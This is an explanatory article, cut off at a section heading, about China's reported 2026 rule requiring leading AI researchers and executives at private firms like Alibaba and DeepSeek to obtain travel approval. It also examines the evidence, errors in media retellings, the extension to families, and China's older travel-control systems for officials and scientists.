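# China's travel approval rule for top AI staff at private firms

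## The May 2026 report and the kinds of travel control

In May 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some of the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before travelling abroad. China has for years controlled the foreign travel of officials, managers of state-owned firms and scientists in sensitive fields, but extending such controls to private companies was new. The government has not published the rule or the names of the people it covers, and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

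The story appeared on May 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), the restrictions apply to people "involved in advanced AI work and considered strategically important to the country". They need approval from "relevant authorities" before travelling overseas, a phrase that doesn't specify which office to ask. Bloomberg presented the curbs as an apparent escalation in China's effort to protect its technology and catch up with the United States. According to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), in Fortune's technology newsletter, those affected include startup founders, researchers and executives. It was unclear whether seniority or role determined who was covered.

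### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba Group, based in Hangzhou, started in 1999 as an online marketplace and grew into one of China's largest e-commerce and cloud computing companies. Its researchers build the Qwen family of language models.

DeepSeek, also in Hangzhou, is far smaller and younger. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems of the time and made people question how much computing power such a model required.

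Both companies release many of their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, the numbers a model has learned in training, and run the model on their own machines. Someone who uses DeepSeek through its website or app gets only the answers, while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Chinese authorities treat open release and online access differently. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. The account also said that online access would fall outside the export controls that Beijing had proposed days earlier. DeepSeek completed its registration in the same year that its leading staff reportedly had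 to start asking permission to travel.

### How good the evidence is

Bloomberg attributed the May story to "people familiar with the matter", who wanted anonymity because the issue was sensitive. It got no reply from China's industry ministry, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) relayed the story in a few lines the same day and added that the news agency could not immediately verify it.

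Dozens of headlines followed, but nearly all of them trace back to the Bloomberg article. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, for instance, is a reprint and adds no new evidence. Its opening sentence is almost the same as Bloomberg's, including the phrase "pivotal sphere" for the field in which China hopes to catch up.

No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied the rule. Foreign correspondents can question the foreign ministry at its regular briefings, but the rule is not mentioned in the ministry's transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 27, 2026*, or in those for May 28 and May 29, in the days after the report. Three days of transcripts are a small sample, and a direct question might have drawn little anyway. When Agence France-Presse asked the ministry in March about reports that China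 had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country, spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

The closest thing to corroboration came four months later, when Bloomberg reported on September 28 that agencies had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some of the people concerned. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of the new report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, stresses the report's qualification that the measures are not a blanket ban on travel by listed specialists or their families. A fuller summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), mentions two sources who told Bloomberg that government departments had already informed several specialists about the need to clear family trips.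 This account of officials notifying particular people is more specific than anything in the opening of the May story, but it comes from the same news organisation, quite possibly drawing on some of the same contacts.

The direct public evidence that agencies keep a list of AI staff who must ask before they travel comes from two Bloomberg reports, which are consistent with each other and which nobody has contradicted. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the list through its own reporting, and no affected researcher has come forward by name. There is also circumstantial support, though it doesn't show that the list exists. The government has since brought into force Order 841, a regulation that lets agencies stop citizens from leaving on grounds of technological security, and the Financial Times reported the Manus case from its own sources. Both make Bloomberg's account more plausible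 because they are consistent with a state that wants more control over its technology specialists' movements.

### What the retellings added

Because so much depends on one article, errors in repeating it matter more than usual. Several have spread so widely that a reader who searches for the rule will probably find them before the original article.

The most consequential error in coverage of the May report concerns passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said that top researchers at private AI companies had to surrender their passports to their employers, and presented this as the substance of Bloomberg's report. The May report contains no such claim. It describes a requirement to get approval, which could apply to researchers who keep their passports. The Next Web seems to have merged this with 2025 reports that DeepSeek staff had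 handed in their passports. The difference affects who enforces the rule. An employer that holds passports can prevent researchers from travelling abroad without permission, but if agencies merely require approval, much depends on whether researchers ask for it and whether anyone at the airport would know if they had not.

The Next Web also wrote that the controls "began at DeepSeek earlier this year" (2026), but the DeepSeek episode dates from 2025, more than a year before the Bloomberg story. The Next Web places the first passport surrenders in a March shortly after R1 had upset expectations, and R1 came out in January 2025. It adds that, at around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported official warnings to AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates those warnings to March 2025. The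 Next Web gives no source for its estimate that the controls were spreading to "several thousand researchers".

AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a page for corporate buyers of AI software, gives another wrong date. It says Bloomberg traced the softer controls to December 2025, when High-Flyer was supposedly holding the passports of some DeepSeek executives. The May report contains nothing of the kind, and the source of the December date is unclear.

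It is unclear when the approval requirement itself began. Bloomberg Law reported in May that agencies "have begun" to impose it. By September, summaries differed on the date. 黃 says the restrictions started earlier in the year, while InternetUA says they started at the beginning of 2026, which may just be a loose translation of the same words.

Other retellings misstated the rule's scope. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* first implies that everyone who works in AI at a private firm needed permission, and later calls the measure a "travel ban". Further down, it correctly describes a list of individuals whom officials picked for their importance to China's AI ambitions, which would probably exclude a junior engineer at a startup.

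The Decoder was more careful, but it said the move "isn't new" when introducing the 2025 advice against trips to the US. The change from advice to a permit requirement is a large part of what Bloomberg reported. Nusca better distinguished the old from the new, noting that restrictions on academics, public employees and state-firm executives go back years, while the focus on AI and the deeper reach into the private sector are new.

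### Five kinds of control

Much of this confusion comes from using the same word, "curbs" or "ban", for measures that work differently. The table lists the five that recur in reporting on Chinese AI staff, from mildest to most severe.

| Control | Who imposes it | What the traveller must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | Government officials | Nothing; the decision stays with the traveller | No formal consequence |
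| Trip reporting | Government authorities | Tell them about the trip beforehand | No reported penalty for AI staff |
| Travel approval | Government agencies | Apply, and wait for permission | No reported penalty for AI staff; means of enforcement unclear |
| Passport custody | An employer or a government office | Hand over the passport and request it for each approved trip | Without the passport, no lawful way across the border |
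| Exit ban | A state authority with the legal power to decide | Stay in China until the ban ends | Border officers stop the traveller |

Travel advice leaves the choice with the person who receives it. The 2025 warnings are the clearest case. Officials worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder. They also worried that the United States might detain an executive as diplomatic leverage, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Next Web. A founder who flew to San Francisco anyway would have broken no rule, but one whose company needed the Chinese government's goodwill might not have felt free to go.

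Trip reporting requires researchers to tell the authorities about a journey in advance. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier directive of this type, under which some AI engineers had to report their overseas travel plans but could still travel freely. Travel approval also requires researchers to submit a form, but they cannot leave until the office grants permission, whereas those who only have to report a trip can go without a reply. If the office never answers a request for approval, the researcher will miss the conference even though no official refused the trip.

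The control Bloomberg described in May is travel approval. It is weaker than a ban because the authorities can grant permission, though no figures exist on how often they do. Its weak point is enforcement. AI Tool Briefing described the new system as "No clearance, no boarding pass", which implies that airlines or border officers check for permission, but the page offers no evidence that they do. An approval rule could work because people with careers and families in China do not want to defy the government. It could also be enforced through one of the two stricter controls, with the employer keeping the passport until approval arrives or an authority issuing a ban against someone who tries to leave without approval. It is unknown which of these, if any, applies to the people on the AI list.

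Passport custody requires no enforcement at the airport, and the government's role is harder to see than in the other kinds of control. The Next Web describes employers who justify it by the staff's possible access to state or commercial secrets. They present it sometimes as company policy and sometimes as official guidance, and the distinction is blurred in practice. An employee may therefore have no government decision to appeal against, only a request from the personnel department. The Next Web calls the result an exit ban "applied informally". The effect can be the same on a given day, but the employee gets the passport back once someone approves a trip, and border officers have no instruction to stop its owner.

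Under an exit ban, neither the traveller nor the employer decides whether the traveller can leave. Order 841 allows the commerce ministry and other agencies to impose such bans, according to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. This Thai report draws on the Japanese news agency Kyodo and describes the practical enforcement as still unclear. Some bans have a fixed term. Citizens who endanger national security while abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years from the date of their return, according to HRIC (2026), the weekly brief of the group Human Rights in China.

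Officials with formal power to stop people from leaving the country may use it without a visible procedure. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from Singapore, where they lived, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

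## Who needs approval and how people are selected

Officials reportedly add people to the list one by one, based on their importance to the country. According to Bloomberg's May account, a listed person must both do advanced AI work and be strategically important to China. A job at Alibaba or DeepSeek or a senior title would not be enough, though either presumably makes an agency more likely to take an interest. No agency has published a definition of strategic importance or an example of someone who narrowly fails to qualify.

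A rule based on job titles would be easier to predict and apply. If the government required approval for every chief technology officer and head of research at the ten largest AI companies, personnel departments could quickly list the people covered. An engineer offered one of those jobs would know that it came with a travel restriction and could turn it down. China's older controls on officials and managers of state-owned firms rely heavily on lists of posts.

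Job titles are a poor guide to who knows what in an AI laboratory. A researcher two years out of university may have worked out why a training run kept failing, while the vice-president above them has not worked on the code. Companies can also rename a job to take it off a list. Assessing people individually avoids both problems, but officials then need to know who did what inside a private company. Employees also can't tell from their contracts whether the restriction applies to them, and find out when an agency tells them.

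The method probably also reflects where these people work. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg noted in September that much of China's AI elite emerged after the release of ChatGPT, mostly at big technology companies and private startups. Few are likely to hold state posts, so a list of such posts would miss most of them.

Accounts of the September report make the criterion less clear. InternetUA mentions the heads of strategically important companies, which would make the firm's importance the test. The Chinese phrase that 黃 uses could mean either important companies or important people who run companies. The Russian technology site SecurityLab, in *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026), lists both the heads of important companies and staff whose work bears on national security. These accounts all translate a few English sentences, so their grammar is weak evidence of the criterion. Still,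 the difference would matter to an executive who runs an important company but doesn't know much about its models.

Researchers are put on the list for their importance and need not have broken any rule, whereas a formal exit ban on technology grounds depends on conduct. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), the relevant article of Order 841 applies where a Chinese citizen violates export controls or the rules governing technology. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, add that the government is not allowed to stop anyone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Bloomberg reported the practice of assessing people individually in May, about two months before the State Council published the regulation, so officials probably did not adopt it to respect the limit that Song and Guan describe.

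### From assessment to answer

According to Bloomberg's sources, an agency assesses a person and notifies them, and from then on they must apply before each trip abroad. Almost no other details of the process are available.

Nobody has reported which agency decides. Bloomberg asked the industry ministry for comment in May, which suggests only that its reporters thought the ministry relevant. Nothing connects the list to the commerce ministry or the National Development and Reform Commission, although both have had roles in stopping other people from leaving. There may be one national list, or several kept by different agencies. The role of employers is also unclear. An official who wants to know which of a paper's forty authors made the decisive contribution would probably have to ask the company, so some cooperation seems likely, willing or not.

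The notification step has slightly better support, because the two sources told Bloomberg about notices on family trips. It is not known whether officials notify people by letter, by telephone or in person, whether they give reasons, or whether they say how long the restriction will last. Some people may also be on the list without knowing it and learn of it only when they try to travel.

No application form has been made public. An agency would presumably want to know the destination, dates and purpose of a trip. It might also ask whom the researcher plans to meet, which would be much harder to answer for a founder negotiating with a foreign investor. If officials reply within three days, a researcher can still accept a late invitation to speak, but a six-week wait rules out most business travel at short notice. None of the accounts gives a deadline for the reply or indicates whether a frequent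 traveller can get approval for several trips at once.

It is unclear whether someone can appeal against a refusal. Order 841 sets out a procedure for formal exit bans. According to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*, the authority must in principle inform the person in writing of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the available remedies, but it may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Nothing suggests that agencies treat a refused trip as an exit ban, so the procedure may not apply to the list. Even if it did, some of the executives might not receive notice, because Bloomberg's sources gave national security as the reason for restricting them.

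No one has described how a name comes off the list, and Bloomberg's sources mentioned only additions. Periodic reviews would make sense because AI know-how ages quickly. Someone who understood the best training methods of 2024 may know little worth protecting by 2027.

It is unclear whether the rule covers trips to Hong Kong and Macao, which are part of China but run their own border controls. Many mainland technology companies meet foreign investors in Hong Kong. Chinese has two common terms for going abroad. 出境, literally "leaving the border", usually includes trips from the mainland to Hong Kong, while 出國, "leaving the country", usually doesn't. 黃 uses both for the same rule, but both are translations of Bloomberg's English, so they don't show whether the rule covers these trips.

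The best clue to whether people on the list need approval to visit Hong Kong comes from *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). An unnamed executive at a well-known mainland AI chip company told the paper that his firm's classified personnel, himself included, had faced travel restrictions for several years, and that even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval. His account is independent of Bloomberg's reporting, but it covers only people with access to state secrets at one company. Agencies may well have adopted the same practice for the list, since a researcher who can enter Hong Kong freely can fly from there to almost anywhere, but no source confirms that they have.

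### Borderline cases

Startup founders are the easiest case because both of Bloomberg's reports include them. Accounts of the September report specify well-known founders, so the head of a leading model developer should expect to be on the list, while the founder of a small company with a niche product almost certainly isn't. Founders who have raised a lot of money but released nothing are harder to classify, because officials would have to guess how important they will become.

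The rule probably also covers junior researchers with a key result, since the May report includes researchers as well as executives and the criterion Bloomberg described sets no minimum rank. But no account describes such a person, and agencies may in practice notice people with titles first. The September accounts focus on founders and company heads, whom an outsider can identify from a website, while identifying a junior researcher takes inside knowledge of who solved which problem. Assessing people individually would have the greatest advantage over a list of job titles in these cases.

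The reports also leave it unclear whether the rule covers senior managers without technical knowledge. They include executives as a group, but a finance chief can't explain how to train a model. He or she does know how many chips the company has, what it plans to build and which foreign firms have asked about buying it. Officials have little reason to restrict such a person if they mainly want to keep know-how in the country, but they would have much more reason if they were worried about whole companies moving abroad. If people are selected by their company's importance, the rule would cover its chief executive regardless of background.

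Chinese citizens who already work for the firm abroad, such as an Alibaba researcher based in Singapore, need no permission to stay there. None of the accounts covers whether they need approval to go back to work after a holiday in China. The Manus founders' case shows that living abroad does not protect a person who returns, although officials stopped them during an investment inquiry and not, as far as anyone has reported, because of the list.

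It is unclear whether the list can include Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies in China, such as an engineer at an American company's Shanghai office. Bloomberg's examples for the list, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are both Chinese companies. RYT9, citing Kyodo, describes Order 841 as aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens at foreign private firms, but that concerns formal exit bans, not the list.

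Foreign nationals are probably outside the rule, although no source says so directly. No account mentions a foreigner on the list, and CMS explains that the technology ground in Order 841 applies to Chinese citizens. A researcher who was born in China but has since taken another nationality is an awkward case, because they may know as much as a colleague who is on the list.

Resigning may not lift the restriction. A restriction tied to a post would normally lapse when someone leaves it, or after a fixed period, but an agency that lists people for their own importance has no obvious reason to remove them when they change jobs. Officials might consider a researcher more important after he or she quits DeepSeek to found a company. Someone who leaves to teach or stops working would have a better case for removal, but no office is known to hear such requests.

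### The extension to families

On September 28, Bloomberg reported that agencies had recently begun telling people that the restrictions now also cover the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies. These relatives need government approval before they go abroad, even for a short trip. The executives do work that the authorities consider vital to national security. Bloomberg's sources said the aim is to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States, and that officials plan to add more people to the list over time. Bloomberg said it was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone whose own travel was already restricted.

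The May report concerned AI staff and did not mention chip companies, which appear alongside AI companies by September. Executives at these firms presumably need approval too, since it would be strange to restrict their children's travel but not their own. 도현정, a reporter at the Korean newspaper Herald Business, supports this reading in *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources as saying that executives in both industries face travel limits because their work is so important to national security. It is unclear when agencies first applied the rule to chip executives.

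Some retellings make the family requirement sound more general than it is. 도현정 describes it as an extension to the immediate families of people who already needed permission, and does not mention Bloomberg's doubt about how many families it covers. The chip executive who spoke to 星島日報 gave a reason to keep that doubt. He said that his wife and children could still travel as before, and that his children could still apply to study abroad. He described himself as one of his company's classified personnel, so he may not be on the list, but his own travel has been restricted for years while his family's has not. 星島日報 nevertheless said in its headline that the families of classified personnel needed approval, the opposite of what its source had told it.

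It is unclear which family members need approval. 黃 mentions only spouses and children, while InternetUA and 도현정 give them as examples of immediate family, which could also include parents. A daughter who attends university in Boston might need approval to return there after a summer at home, while a husband with a foreign passport might not need any. It is also unclear whether relatives apply themselves or the executive applies for them. No text of the rule is public. According to SecurityLab, officials have not published the posts, companies or criteria that trigger the family requirement, and the published border rules do not list such restrictions as a separate general category.

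China's existing limits on key university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-firm executives sometimes covered their families too, 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, a later report for Newtalk. The new extension to relatives came five months after Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, but 黃 points out there is no evidence that the Manus case directly caused it.

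The fear of leaks doesn't explain the family requirement very well. 吳 says officials want to stop technology from leaking through close relatives, though no official appears to have said so in public. A spouse could carry documents or a hard drive out of the country, but so could a friend or a courier, and sending files over a network is faster. A spouse usually couldn't pass on a researcher's tacit knowledge, the know-how that papers and code leave out.

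Permanent departure is a more likely concern, though this is an inference. The only support for it among the accounts is 吳's remark that outside observers, whom 吳 doesn't name, suspect the government of wanting to prevent whole families from fleeing, whatever it says about protecting their safety. An agency that approves a week at a conference in Vancouver presumably needs some confidence that the researcher will come back, and a family at home provides it. If the family can fly out on holiday the same week, that confidence is gone, because the whole household could emigrate using a permit for one short trip. Requiring approval for relatives too lets officials see that the trips coincide and refuse one of them.

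On this reading, the requirement might even make officials more willing to let executives travel for work, because their families would be easier to keep at home, though there is no evidence either way. It would do much less to stop an unmarried researcher in their twenties from leaving for good. Founders and senior executives, whom the September accounts mention most, are more likely to have a spouse and children.

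## The older approval system for officials, state-firm managers and scientists

Chinese public employees needed permission for private trips abroad long before AI researchers did. Their employers have mostly put the rules in writing, and universities often post theirs online, so outsiders can see how the process works from the first form to the return of the passport.

Until the early 2000s, the state controlled nearly everyone's travel through the workplace. Under exit rules of 1986, revised in 1994, citizens who wanted to go abroad for private reasons had to apply to the local police and submit their employer's opinion of the trip. The police had 30 days to answer, or 60 in remote areas, and applicants who thought a refusal was unlawful could appeal to the police one level up. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Ministry of Public Security began issuing passports "on demand" in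 late 2002, though never in Tibet or Xinjiang. Xinhua's *China simplifies passport applications in 2003* (2004) reported that residents of 101 major cities could apply with just an identity card and a household registration booklet.

The state controlled travel by its own staff more tightly. A national rule on private travel by "state personnel" dates from 2003, in the middle of this relaxation. In 2014 the Communist Party's Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers, called for closer supervision of leading officials' travel, and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou rewrote its rules accordingly that October. In a 2015 notice, the department and the police ministry ordered a clean-up of improperly obtained travel documents. The medical school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University cites the 2003 rule as a basis for its own procedure, and also cites the 2015 notice.

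### From registration to the return of the passport

Zhejiang Wanli College, in the eastern city of Ningbo, issued its current rules in June 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg's first report on AI staff. The college registers managers from the middle level up and academics with the rank of associate professor or its equivalent. It also registers people whom the government has honoured or selected for its talent programmes, and anyone who works or recently worked with state secrets.

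An employer registers staff by giving their names to the police office that issues passports. The campus security office does this at Southeast University in Nanjing, and the personnel office does it at Hangzhou Normal University, where it also reports changes and asks the police to take people off the register. A registered employee needs the employer's consent to get a new travel document. At Wanli, the college's Party organisation department writes a letter for the employee to take to the passport office. Without this requirement, someone whose passport was in the college safe could report it lost and apply for another.

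Wanli's staff must hand in a new passport for custody within ten days of collecting it. People who join the register through a promotion have ten days from the announcement. The rule also covers permits for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but it is still unclear whether the rule for people on the AI list does.

An employee who wants to travel fills in an online form with the details of the trip and a written pledge. The employee's department checks the form first, then the Party organisation department and, for most applicants, a member of the college leadership. The Party secretary makes the final decision for managers in Party posts, the president for administrative managers, the personnel office for professors, and the head of the college's secrecy group for people who work with state secrets. Each approval covers one trip, and the traveller can't change the destination or itinerary afterwards.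 The employee signs for the passport once the approval is complete.

Wanli must refuse travel approval to criminal suspects, people a court has barred from leaving the country over an unfinished civil case, and people under investigation by discipline, security or secrecy officials. It must also refuse anyone whose departure might harm the state or cause major losses to national interests, or whose travel is unsuitable for some other reason. These last grounds are broad enough for the college to refuse almost any applicant.

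On private trips, Wanli's travellers may not attend academic conferences, discuss research cooperation or accept funding from foreign businesses. Guangzhou University generally turns down staff who want to use a private trip to give a paper. None of the accounts of the AI list separates private trips from work trips, and the line would be hard to draw for a startup founder.

The traveller returns the passport within ten days of coming home. Anyone who visited or passed through a "special" country (the college does not define the term) also fills in a record of the trip.

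Many employers also limit how often people can go abroad. Wanli normally allows its managers one private trip a year, of up to 15 days. In 2019, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, set a similar limit of one trip a year for registered staff and two for everyone else. It allowed up to three in special cases, such as when the state had sent a close relative abroad to work or study.

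### Who was covered before 2026

The system mainly covered officials and administrators. Sun Yat-sen University, for example, applied its 2014 rules to everyone ranked deputy division head or above, including managers at its hospitals and businesses.

Managers of state-owned firms count as public officials under Article 15 of the Supervision Law, as Song and Guan (2026) explain in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. Under the Party's rule on officials' personal affairs, leaders and middle managers of centrally owned firms, and leaders of firms owned by provinces and cities, must declare their passports and private trips. They must also report a spouse or child who has settled abroad or has lived there continuously for more than a year. The state was therefore already monitoring some families before September 2026, but it collected this information from the official, and the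 rule did not require relatives to ask permission.

University researchers could be registered because of their standing, even if they managed nobody. Hangzhou Normal University registered recipients of special government allowances, young or middle-aged scientists with outstanding contributions, and members of government talent programmes. Agencies reportedly choose people for the AI list in a similar way, except that professors know whether they have received an allowance. The university also reserved the right to add anyone else it thought necessary, so staff could not be completely sure from the written criteria whether they would be registered.

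### Classified personnel and the years after they leave

吳 counts nuclear scientists among those already restricted, presumably under the Law on Guarding State Secrets. The revised law took effect on May 1, 2024, and NPC Observer, a site that follows Chinese legislation, has compared it with the 2010 text. Article 43 defines classified personnel as people who work in posts involving state secrets, and divides them into core, important and general grades. Article 45 requires classified personnel to get approval before leaving China. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

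The 2010 law already contained that travel rule. It also restricted the jobs people could take during the "declassification period" (脱密期) after they left a classified post. Article 46 of the 2024 law restricts their travel abroad during that period as well. Some employers were already doing this. The 2019 rules of the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping covered retired staff who were still in their declassification period, and the institute generally refused private trips by core classified personnel.

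The law's implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, set out the procedure. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion on each trip, and whoever has authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel makes the decision. The traveller gets secrecy training beforehand and must report on the stay abroad. When someone leaves the post, the employer takes back secret documents, cuts off access to classified systems and sets the length of the declassification period. Neither the law nor the regulations set a minimum or maximum for that period.

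A woman who left a state-owned bank in Nanjing waited six months to get her passport back, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *China Demands Teachers Surrender Passports*. In a case better known in China, a private company hired a researcher surnamed Zhang from a state rocket-engine institute in Xi'an in 2018 and raised his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. The institute responded that he was an important classified employee and had to serve a two-year declassification period.

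In *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制*, the legal scholar Xie Decheng (2021) uses Zhang's case to distinguish the declassification period, which is a duty to the state, from an ordinary non-compete clause, which is a private-law duty to the company. Xie objects that the employer decides a matter in which it has an interest, since it can use secrecy to hold on to staff whom a competitor wants. He proposes that a panel outside the company settle disputes and that employees receive compensation. The 2024 law provides for compensation or other benefits for people whose rights suffer because of secrecy, but the employer still sets the length of the period.

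These rules can apply to private companies. A firm that wants to do weapons research or build classified computer systems must pass a secrecy review, and the staff it assigns to secret work must generally be Chinese nationals, according to the implementing regulations. Such work could explain why the chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao described himself as classified.

It is much less likely to explain the AI list. Under Article 2 of the law, a state secret is a matter that affects national security and interests, has been designated through a legal procedure, and may be known only to certain people for a certain time. A method of training a language model doesn't become a state secret just because it is valuable. The government could designate some of an AI company's work, but that work would then have to stay out of the kind of papers and model releases that made the company known. No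 account of the list describes the people on it as classified personnel.

### The spread to teachers and bank clerks

The restrictions spread unevenly beyond people with power or access to secrets. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) describes an October 2019 notice in which Taizhou University in Zhejiang told staff to get approval for any private trip abroad, and a similar notice from April 2014 on the Shanghai University of Sport's website. Both notices came well before the wave of press coverage in 2024, so some of the restrictions that looked new that year were probably older ones that reporters had just noticed.

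By 2018, the same broadcaster had reported in *China Curbs Teachers' Overseas Travel, Recalls Passports 'Nationwide'* that schoolteachers in Fujian, Shandong and Inner Mongolia had to get approval before going abroad, and that those in the cities of Xiamen and Tai'an also had to hand in their passports. Teachers in Xinjiang and Tibet had been under similar restrictions for several years. Most of the sources were anonymous, but an official at Xiamen's education bureau confirmed by telephone that passports were being collected. The official, who had also handed in a passport, believed the order was national but could not explain its purpose.

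By 2023 some rules covered whole university departments. In April that year Wuhan University's computer science department gave its faculty seven days to hand in any new passport, according to a notice that Radio Free Asia found. Some academics with the skills that AI companies want were therefore subject to passport custody about three years before the reported AI list, because they worked for a public university. In November 2023 Beijing Forestry University issued travel rules for permanent staff, contract workers and retirees. In 2024 Guangzhou University told all its employees to apply at least five days before a holiday trip, even to visa-free countries.

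In the summer of 2024, a bank employee in Guangdong told Radio Free Asia that everyone in the banking system had to apply at least ten working days before a trip, and that some cities allowed only one or two trips a year. A Wuhan resident with relatives in education said a trip to Hong Kong required three rounds of approval, from the school, the district education bureau and the city bureau.

In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that the system had expanded that year to ordinary employees of schools, universities, local governments and state-owned firms. It counted at least six local education offices that had demanded teachers' passports, in Hubei, Anhui, Sichuan, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Henan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Students influenced by Western ideology... China orders teachers to undergo passport checks*. In February 2025 Human Rights Watch reported that the system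 also covered hospital staff. Rules still differ between employers. Zhejiang Normal University, in rules from April 2026, requires all staff to get approval before a private trip but registers only some of them with the police.

The authorities say they want to prevent corruption and leaks of state secrets, according to Human Rights Watch. That is a better reason to hold the passport of an official who might flee with stolen money than that of a kindergarten teacher. He Peirong, an activist and former teacher who now lives abroad, told Radio Free Asia that the restrictions seemed aimed at parents who send a child overseas to study as the first step in moving the whole family. If she is right, the state was already using travel approval to limit emigration, as well as to prevent leaks, before it required approval for AI researchers' families.

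### What changes at a private firm

Employees who break these rules mostly face discipline from their employer. Wanli first criticizes people who don't hand in their passports, and in serious cases refuses to consider their travel applications for the following year. It treats trips without approval more severely and will report them to the police, state security and disciplinary authorities. But Song and Guan stress that a missing approval or an unreturned passport is generally an internal administrative matter and does not by itself amount to an exit ban. A professor who kept her passport and flew to Tokyo without asking would therefore normally get through passport control and face the consequences at work when she returned. Even if her university had approved the trip, she could still be stopped by an exit ban that another authority had imposed.

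This is usually enough in the public sector because the state pays the salary. The Party also has a say in promotions, and at many universities the Party office that keeps managers' passports also handles their appointments. A dean who ignores the travel rules therefore annoys the people who will consider him for vice-president. Many employees also know the terms in advance. Employers must vet people before giving them a classified post, and an academic at Wanli can look up which promotion will end her free use of her passport.

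Advance notice makes the restriction fairer, but it may not be necessary when an employer has enough power over people's careers. The teachers in Xiamen had not expected to give up their passports when they took their jobs, but they handed them in anyway.

The state has much less of that power over a researcher at DeepSeek or Alibaba. The researcher has no government post to lose, and the company decides on pay and promotion. Someone who resigned over a travel restriction could probably find another well-paid job within weeks. A private AI researcher is also not normally a public official, because that status depends on the public functions a person performs, according to Song and Guan. They add that Order 841 did not create a new general approval system for leaving the country. Even within the older system, NingboTech University can leave managers who are foreign or formally employed elsewhere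 off the register and let them keep their passports, although its approval rules still apply to their private trips.

The government can get around this by working through the company. An AI firm needs official goodwill for licences and contracts, and it has power over its staff that the state lacks. It could write travel approval into new employment contracts or keep people's passports, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025. But its interests only partly match the government's. It may welcome a rule that makes its researchers harder to poach, but it also needs them to meet customers and recruit abroad. It also loses most of its hold on employees when they resign, unless they are classified and must serve a declassification period.

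Officials have to deal with founders directly, because founders who went through the company would be asking their own personnel department for their passports. Short of an exit ban, officials could add founders to the police register, if the law allowed it for people outside the public sector. The police could then refuse to issue a new passport without official consent, but a founder who still had a valid passport could keep using it until it expired. There are no reports that agencies have registered AI staff in this way.

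## The controls of 2025: travel advice, trip reports and DeepSeek passports

The earliest known controls on AI staff at private Chinese companies were advisory. On February 28, 2025 (already March 1 in China), the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, as Bloomberg did a year later. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered questions from Reuters, according to the agency's summary, Timsina's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025).

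The advice was for executives at leading companies in AI and other strategically sensitive industries, such as robotics. It covered travel to the United States and its allies, except for trips that were absolutely necessary. Officials issued it in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. Summaries of the Journal's article don't mention Shenzhen, where Tencent is based, but this may only reflect which executives spoke to the newspaper. It is unclear whether a national ministry coordinated the advice or local officials acted on their own sense of what the central government wanted.

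The same summaries describe officials as "instructing", "advising" or "warning" the executives. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* and The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* both note that there was no formal ban. But earlier in February President Xi Jinping had met the heads of China's big technology companies and, according to GZERO Media, urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". An executive who had just attended that meeting would probably not have treated the advice as optional.

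### What officials feared

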